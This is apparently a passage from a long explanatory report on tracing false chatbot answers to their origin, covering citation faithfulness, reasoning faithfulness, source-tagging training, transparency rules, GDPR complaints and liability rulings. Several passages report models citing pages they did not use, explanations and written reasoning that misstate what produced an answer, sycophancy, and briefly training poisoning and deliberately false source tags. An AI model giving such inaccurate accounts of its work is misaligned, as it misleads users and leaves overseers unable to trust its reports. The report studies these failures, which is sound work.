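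The broadcasters compete with chatbots for readers and graded the answers themselves, so the percentages deserve some caution, though the examples are easy to verify. The results also describe products from the spring of 2025. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent about six months later, which suggests improvement, but the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants in the first round. The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered the EBU's call in July for rules on AI and news, still gave the figures from October 2025.

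### Whether the model used the page it cites

The journalists could judge whether a page supported a sentence, but not whether the model had used it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the model also received the page and the page had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model learned during training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers from that training alone, and then cites a page that says so. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the answer looks the same as it would if the model had relied on the page.

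To test for it, they used Command R+, a model that Cohere built to answer with citations. They gave it questions that people had typed into Google, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage, and ran the model again. A model that cites passages for their content should ignore the addition. Among answers that repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time when the passage was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

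These figures lack a baseline, because a model might cite the altered passage even without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and subtracted that baseline:

effect = *P*(cites the passage | words added) − *P*(cites the passage | no words added).

Subtracting the baseline matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On the Google questions, the model cited such a passage somewhere in its answer in 58 of 69 cases (84 percent) with the added words and in all 69 without them, so the effect was −16 percentage points. The 55 percent for Command R+ is therefore hard to interpret.

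The baseline is zero for relevant passages that the model had not cited. When the researchers altered such a passage, the citation moved to it for 14.0 percent of claims on the Google questions, 14.8 and 9.1 percent on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and only 2.9 percent on a set based on web text. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the cartoon summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt.

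Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning to search and answer correctly. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web-text questions. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. This makes sense because the reward depended mainly on the final answer, and models were not penalized for citing the wrong page.

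The model may have moved its citations simply because it was following instructions to cite the passages, since the altered passage does contain part of the answer once the researchers have added the words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the cases by hand. The test also shows only what the label depends on, not whether the model got Ledger's name from the article or from its training, because the label would move in either case.

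*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a more direct test of where the answer came from. The researchers find a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and generate the answer again. The model used the passages if it gives the false value, and relied on memory if it repeats the original. They discard cases where the model gives both values or neither, or where the question contains the original value.

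For Kalai's birthday, one would change "15 June" to, say, "20 August" in every retrieved passage. If the model still answered "15 June", one would have to look for the source of the error in the training data. If it answered "20 August", that would show that it follows the passages, but it might also have answered "15 June" without them. In that case, either the passages or the training data would have been enough to produce the error, and correcting the web page would not remove it.

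A user can try a rough version of this test by turning off web search and asking the question several times in new chats. If the model keeps giving the wrong date, it can produce the error without the page. If it never gives that date, the page probably contributed. Pasting in the page's text with a changed date is closer to the researchers' method, though a user cannot hold the system prompt and the other search results constant.

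### Asking the model for its reasons

When a user asks a chatbot where it learned something, the program adds the question to the conversation and the model continues the text as before. If search results are still in the conversation, the model can refer to them, but it has no record of its training to consult. The model generates a reply such as "from Kalai's university homepage" in the same way it generated the date. The homepage may be worth opening, but the reply is not evidence that the model learned the date there.

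A model's explanations of how it reached an answer have a similar problem. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked for its method, Claude described the one taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This description, which the model had learned from human explanations, did not match its own computation.

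Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit what produced a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Both models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

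The opposite failure is a stated step that made no difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a test by Tutek and colleagues that makes the model unlearn the knowledge in one reasoning step at a time and checks whether its answer changes. Tutek and colleagues count the reasoning as faithful if at least one step matters. The 2026 work adds a graded score,

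(number of steps whose removal changes the answer) / (total number of steps).

If only one of four reasoning steps matters, the reasoning passes the original test but scores only 0.25 on the new one. Suppose a model's reasoning about Kalai included the step "the homepage gives 15 June". If the model still gave the same date after unlearning that claim, the step would not have affected the answer. A changed answer is weaker evidence that the step mattered, because unlearning can also damage related knowledge. The test requires the model's weights, so users of a commercial chatbot cannot run it.

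How much a model relies on its written reasoning also depends on the task. Wallat and colleagues cite earlier work in which models relied on it heavily for some tasks, but for others produced it only as a justification afterwards. Even entirely faithful reasoning would show only how the model got from the question to the answer, not which document it had learned a false fact from.

### Models trained to name their sources

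A developer can try to provide that missing link during training. In 2024 Khalifa and colleagues proposed source-aware training and demonstrated it on synthetic data. Each pretraining document carries an identifier, which the model learns to associate with the document's content. Further training teaches the model to give the identifier when someone asks for a source.

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, work with whole datasets instead of single documents. They argue that tracking every example would cost too much, and that behaviour usually comes from the overall character of a dataset. Each dataset gets its own tag, and the model trains on every example in two forms. In the ordinary form it learns to give the answer. In the other form the prompt begins with a special debug token, and the model learns to give the answer followed by the dataset's tag. Training minimizes

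*L* = *L*<sub>answer</sub> + *β* · *L*<sub>answer and tag</sub>,

where *β* sets the weight of the second task. Afterwards, the model answers normally unless the prompt contains the debug token.

Mo and colleagues tested this on two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters and five datasets, including biographies of invented authors, medical advice and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The models named the right dataset for about 96 percent of their answers to questions held back from training, averaged over the datasets. They were also right on every rewritten question about the invented authors, and did well when the answer was a single letter, which gives text-matching methods almost nothing to compare.

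However, a separate model with 1 billion parameters, trained to sort answers by dataset, did slightly better, at about 98 percent, without access to the internals of the model that wrote the answers. High accuracy therefore does not require information about what caused an answer, because the five datasets differ so much in subject and style.

The results on the hazardous-knowledge questions show that a model can recognize a dataset without tracing the cause of its answer. The Qwen model answered 77.1 percent of these questions correctly before any of this training and 78.2 percent afterwards, so it must have learned most of the answers in its original pretraining. Yet in debug mode it attributed all its answers to the new dataset. Mo and colleagues did not remove a dataset and retrain the model to see which answers changed. When a false answer has no source, such as a guessed birthday, the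 model could likewise tag it with the dataset that the question resembles.

The method also depends on the developer, who has to tag the data before training and control the debug token. Adding it to a finished model like DeepSeek-V3 would require further training, and an outsider who did this could tag only their own data. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could also deliberately train a model to give false tags, which would make invented information look well sourced. If a company offered such tags, users would have to trust its labelling.

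### Whether sources help people catch errors

A link can help only readers who open it. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. Such surveys rely on self-reports and don't measure how many errors people notice.

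In a controlled experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, unless the explanations contradicted themselves. This supports showing links, because a reader can check a fact against a linked page even if the model didn't use that page.

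No comparable experiment seems to exist for training text. Users of Ai2's chat site can already use OLMoTrace to open training documents that match a response. Some may notice an error that way, but others may wrongly assume a highlighted sentence has been confirmed.

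## What developers disclose and what the law requires

When links and explanations don't reveal where a false answer came from, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes. Companies publish much more about how their models should behave than about the text and rewards used to train them. The European Union and California now require developers to describe their training data, but not in enough detail to trace a specific error, such as a wrong birthday, to its source.

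### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford and other universities have graded AI companies on transparency since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, published in December, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models, giving one point for each sufficient disclosure. The questions cover the data and computing power behind the model, the model itself, and its use after release. Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed on 89.4 percent of them. Companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

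The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

Much of the fall comes from changes in which companies were scored. The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, whose scores average 21.5, and dropped several companies from the year before. Scores for the nine companies in both editions fell by an average of only 5 to 6 points, calculated from the changes listed by Wan and colleagues and in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Seven of the nine scored lower, while IBM gained 31 points and the business software company Writer gained 16.

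Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the rest became stricter, so a company could lose points without publishing any less. Six companies did not submit a report, so the researchers compiled one for each from public sources. These reports scored about half as high as those the companies wrote, partly because companies often used their own reports to disclose new information.

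Still, some companies did stop disclosing information. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs said its training text contained 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025 neither company disclosed these facts. Whether the trend has continued is unclear, because no 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

Two groups of questions matter most for tracing errors. The twelve on data acquisition cover topics such as the five largest sources of each kind of data and the instructions given to people who wrote training examples. The five on data properties cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether outsiders could reproduce it.

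| Company | Total score | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 41 | 31% | 15% |

Even a fairly high score on data acquisition may not help an investigator. AI21 Labs met eleven of those twelve criteria, but nobody outside the company can search its training text for Kalai's birthday. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), only IBM lets outsiders such as auditors see its data and describes the data well enough for others to reproduce it. However, IBM was scored on Granite 3.3, and Lin and colleagues listed the pretraining data of the later Granite 4.1 as undisclosed.

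DeepSeek earned its one point for data properties by stating how much data it used. Publishing a model's weights evidently doesn't lead companies to publish its data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Olmo 3 and other fully open models show that publishing the data is possible.

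### What companies publish about alignment

Companies disclose more about how they want their models to behave. On average, they met 67 percent of the four criteria on this subject, which include whether the system prompt is public. Anthropic met all four and OpenAI met three.

The best-known documents of this kind are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both include instructions for the model to be honest about what it doesn't know. A reader can use them to judge whether an invented birthday goes against the company's intentions. The documents can't show why the model invented it, because they describe the aim of training rather than its result.

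System cards add test results. Anthropic's cards, for instance, report how often a model answers wrongly and how often it abstains. But these rates do not explain why a model gave a particular answer, and the cards disclose little about training. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces everything the GPT-5 card discloses about training data, a single sentence that names the public internet, partner companies, users, human trainers and researchers as sources.

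Only about half of the companies in the index described the stages of training and the objective of each, fewer than in earlier editions. Meta had previously disclosed both, along with its instructions for creating data, but did not do so for Llama 4.

An investigator who wants to know why a chatbot guesses birthdays instead of admitting ignorance would need much more specific records:

| Record | What it could show | What outsiders usually get |
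|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Whether confident dates won against "I don't know" | A general description of data sources |
| Instructions to raters | Whether raters had to check facts or could reward a confident tone | Little or nothing, with exceptions such as IBM |
| Reward signals and their weights | Whether a guess scored higher than an admission of ignorance | Partial accounts after an incident |
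| Log of training changes | Which change came just before the error became common | A public list of model versions |

All 13 companies publish a change log to inform users about new versions, but the log doesn't have to mention a new reward signal. OpenAI, for example, described one such signal, thumbs-up ratings, only after it had withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o. The index's 100 questions don't specifically cover preference pairs or the weights of reward signals, so a company could get a perfect score without showing outsiders why its model tends to guess.

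### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models on the European market, including free and open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The obligation took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that came onto the market before August 2025. DeepSeek released V3, the model that gave made-up dates for Kalai's birthday, in December 2024, so its summary is not yet due.

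Developers have to fill in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers all stages of training, including alignment, but in little detail.

| Kind of data | What the developer must disclose | Use in tracing a wrong birthday |
|---|---|---|
| All text | Its size, as one of three ranges | None |
| Large public datasets | Name and link | Anyone can search the dataset for the date |
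| Websites that the developer crawled | The top 10 percent of domains by amount of content | Shows that the developer used a large site, but not which pages |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether the developer used any, and whether it was text, images or another type | None |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services | Almost none |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it | Suggests where the model may have picked up a habit |
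| Pages retrieved while answering | Nothing | None |

The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3 would be in the same range as a model trained on a thousandth as much text. Developers also don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

The list of domains would probably leave out the page that caused a given error. A professor's homepage contains too little text to be among the top 10 percent of domains. The list also covers only sites that the developer crawled or had someone crawl for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so the developer need not list the domain of a page that reached the model through it.

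For errors that come from post-training, the most useful disclosure may be the names of the models that generated the synthetic data. Xiao and Aranguri's experiment with OLMo 2 showed that the choice of these source models can matter a great deal. An outsider who found the same odd habit in a model and one of its named sources could suspect that the habit came from that source, but would still need the training examples to test this.

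The European Commission deliberately left these details out. It reasoned that a summary should be comprehensive but not technically detailed, and that developers may keep their exact methods of selecting data and training models secret. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a particular site missing from the list.

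### How companies have complied

Most large developers ignored the form for the first year, when the AI Office could not yet impose penalties. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). In March, Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not used the form (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*, 2026).

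Many more summaries appeared around the time enforcement began. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group that includes Blankvoort and Pandit, had listed 80 on its website, *GPAI Training Transparency*. In a preliminary analysis, the group also identified 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it could find none. They include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.5 and several Granite 4 models from IBM, the company that did best in the transparency index.

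The group grades each summary from A+ to F on transparency (how clear and complete it is) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
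| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The grades reflect the group's own reading of the law, not a decision by the AI Office. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes faults in the summaries available in August. Most developers named Common Crawl as a source but did not say which of its dated releases they had used. No developer listed the websites it had crawled, even though the form asks for them. Some used vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" take certain steps to filter illegal content.

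Errors in GPT-3 are harder to trace because OpenAI did not name the Common Crawl releases it used. With that information, the QUT researchers who studied "vegetative electron microscopy" could have searched a much smaller collection for the bad scans.

A completed form may also reveal very little. The blogger Maynard compared summaries and found that Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered "yes" for every category of data: public, licensed, private, crawled, user and AI-generated. Their answers therefore don't rule out any possible source of an error. The summary for Apertus is more informative because its developers say they used public datasets and did not run their own crawler, so someone tracing an error in Apertus knows where to search and can download the data.

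### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the AI Office can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers. The maximum fine for a missing or inadequate summary is 15 million euros or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. According to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*, the timetable for training summaries stayed the same.

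So far, enforcement has concentrated on security. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *AI round up August 2026* (2026) reports that they concerned tests for cybersecurity risks, safeguards against unauthorized actions, and responses to incidents. In November the Commission was again questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, says the AI Office is also investigating whether companies comply with the rules on summaries.

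Anyone can now complain to the AI Office about a suspected violation, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Someone who gets a false answer from a model could therefore complain that the model has no summary. But when the AI Office checks a summary, it does not examine whether the developer trained on a particular text. Even a successful complaint would produce only a better summary, which wouldn't tell the complainant where the error came from.

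### California's law

California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. The summary must include, among other points, the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the period of collection, and whether the data contains copyrighted works, personal information or AI-generated text. The law applies to systems released since 2022, including some older models for which EU summaries are not yet due. It sets no penalty of its own.

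PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that in their first disclosures under the statute, OpenAI and Anthropic described their training data broadly and withheld details about individual datasets that they consider commercially sensitive. A reader who learns that a model was trained on public web pages collected over several years can't tell whether any of those pages gave 15 June as Kalai's birthday.

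xAI sued California in December 2025 to block the law. It argued that the required disclosures would destroy the value of its trade secrets and force it to speak against its will. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Even if California wins, the law requires only a summary, and nothing in it obliges a developer to reveal preference pairs or reward signals.

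### People harmed by false statements

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over data about themselves, so a person can file a complaint over a single false answer about them. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 lets people have errors corrected. Article 15 lets people ask a company what data it holds about them and request "any available information" about where it came from.

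The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has tested these rights against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or delete the date. OpenAI said it could not block the date without also blocking other information about the person. Noyb also complained that OpenAI had not adequately disclosed what data it processed about the person or where the data came from.

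The false date, like DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai, may have no source. OpenAI could search its training text for the date and name any page that contains it. If it found no such page, it could say so, which would suggest that the model invented the date rather than copied it. Either result would be useful to the person, and OpenAI would not have to publish its training data.

Correcting the date is harder. Removing a page with the wrong date from the next round of training data helps only if that page caused the error. Blocking the answer works whatever the cause, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged and may block true statements too.

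In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, this time in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. The case is now with the Irish regulator, because OpenAI's European headquarters are in Dublin.

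A few details such as Holmen's home town could match by chance, so a correct one does not prove that the model had learned about him. If it had, the answer would combine true information about him with a familiar kind of crime story. A search for a page calling Holmen a murderer might then find nothing, even if OpenAI's training text contained both the true details and many reports of similar crimes. A full answer to a request for sources would have to cover the true details as well.

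The EU's training summaries can't replace these rights. The European Commission expects the summaries to help people enforce data protection law, but states in its notice that they don't substitute for the information that companies owe individuals. A separate omnibus law that would amend the GDPR was still awaiting final approval in July 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues.

### Who answers for a false statement

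Courts have begun to decide whether companies are liable for what their chatbots say. In recent cases from the United States, Germany and China, the result did not depend on where the false statement came from.

In the American case, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it generated a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It noted that OpenAI warned users about errors and that the journalist had not believed the claim, and it found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

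The Hamburg Regional Court reached a different result in September 2025, after Grok falsely claimed that taxpayers' money funded the German campaign group Campact. The court issued a preliminary injunction and treated Grok's claim as xAI's own statement.

In a case before China's Hangzhou Internet Court, a chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus and promised compensation if the information was wrong. The court held, in a ruling that became widely known in January 2026, that the promise did not bind the company. It applied the ordinary rule that a provider is liable only if it was at fault, and found that the company had warned users and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy.

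The legal standard affects how much tracing matters. Someone who only wants a company to stop repeating a falsehood, as Campact did, can rely on the chatbot's answer as evidence. Tracing is more useful when a claimant has to prove fault, because it could show whether the company ignored a known error in its data or chose a reward that favoured guessing over caution. Only the company has the records needed to trace the error, so secrecy makes fault harder to prove. A company that had taken reasonable care could use the same records in its defence.

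These cases don't establish a general rule in any of the three countries. The American and Chinese rulings came from trial courts, and the German one was a preliminary decision. The cases also concerned different harms, from a damaged reputation to wrong information about a campus.

### Arguments for and against secrecy

Companies give several reasons for withholding information. In the transparency index, Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 questions. Google acknowledged not disclosing information for 30, and sometimes explained why. It argued, for example, that details about training data could help someone poison that data, and that details about computing and model design could reveal trade secrets.

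Open Future, a European think tank, argues that completed EU summaries of training data would expose no meaningful trade secrets, because all major developers probably pretrain on nearly the same public web text. That is plausible for the list of crawled domains, though outsiders can't confirm it without the lists. The argument is much weaker for the records needed to trace an error, because two companies can start from the same web pages and still differ in how they filter the text, generate new examples and reward answers. An investigator would want to see the AI-generated training data, but the think tank Bruegel observes that developers are increasingly secretive about it because it has become important to their competitiveness.

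Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their data. Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle one such case. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the EU's disclosure rules could expose developers to claims elsewhere. This risk helps explain companies' silence but doesn't fully justify it, since rights holders need the information to find out whether they have a claim. Still, even developers that acted lawfully have reason for concern, because they may have to pay to defend themselves.

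The experiment with 250 planted documents shows that Google's concern about poisoning is reasonable. A detailed list of sources could help someone poison a company's next model, though not one that is already finished. This is an argument against publishing exactly which small sites a company collects from and how its filters work. It is a weaker reason to withhold the version of Common Crawl used for a model already on the market.

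**Privacy** is probably the strongest argument against publishing everything. Training text can contain private information, and preference data may include conversations with users. If OpenAI published all of it so that Holmen could find the source of one false story, it could harm many other people. Removing names first would protect some of them, but investigators need those names to search the data.

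Vetted auditors could avoid much of this conflict. The developer would keep its data, and an auditor would search it for a particular name or claim. For a disputed birthday, the auditor could report how often the training text gives each date and describe any page that gives the false one. The auditor could also run the reward model on a guessed date and on "I don't know", and report which scored higher. IBM already gives outside parties access to its training data, so this is practical for at least some companies.

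Searching the training data would cost little compared with training the model, because an auditor could use one index, like those built for Olmo 3, to investigate many complaints. Retraining the model to prove that a particular page caused an answer would rarely be worth the cost for a single complaint.

Auditing also has disadvantages. The public has to trust an auditor whose evidence it can't see, much as it has to trust a company's own report, though an independent auditor has less reason to protect the company. Each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. If the company chooses which files the auditor may see, the auditor may miss the relevant ones. The auditor would therefore need access to the data for every training stage and a way to check that it is complete.

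The EU already has some of the powers needed to trace a false answer. According to Yicai's report, the AI Office can demand technical documents and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. But the office uses these powers to supervise companies, and neither the AI Act's summary requirement nor AB 2013 entitles a person to have an auditor trace a false answer. Someone in Holmen's position can ask the company for the source under the GDPR, but the company itself does the search.
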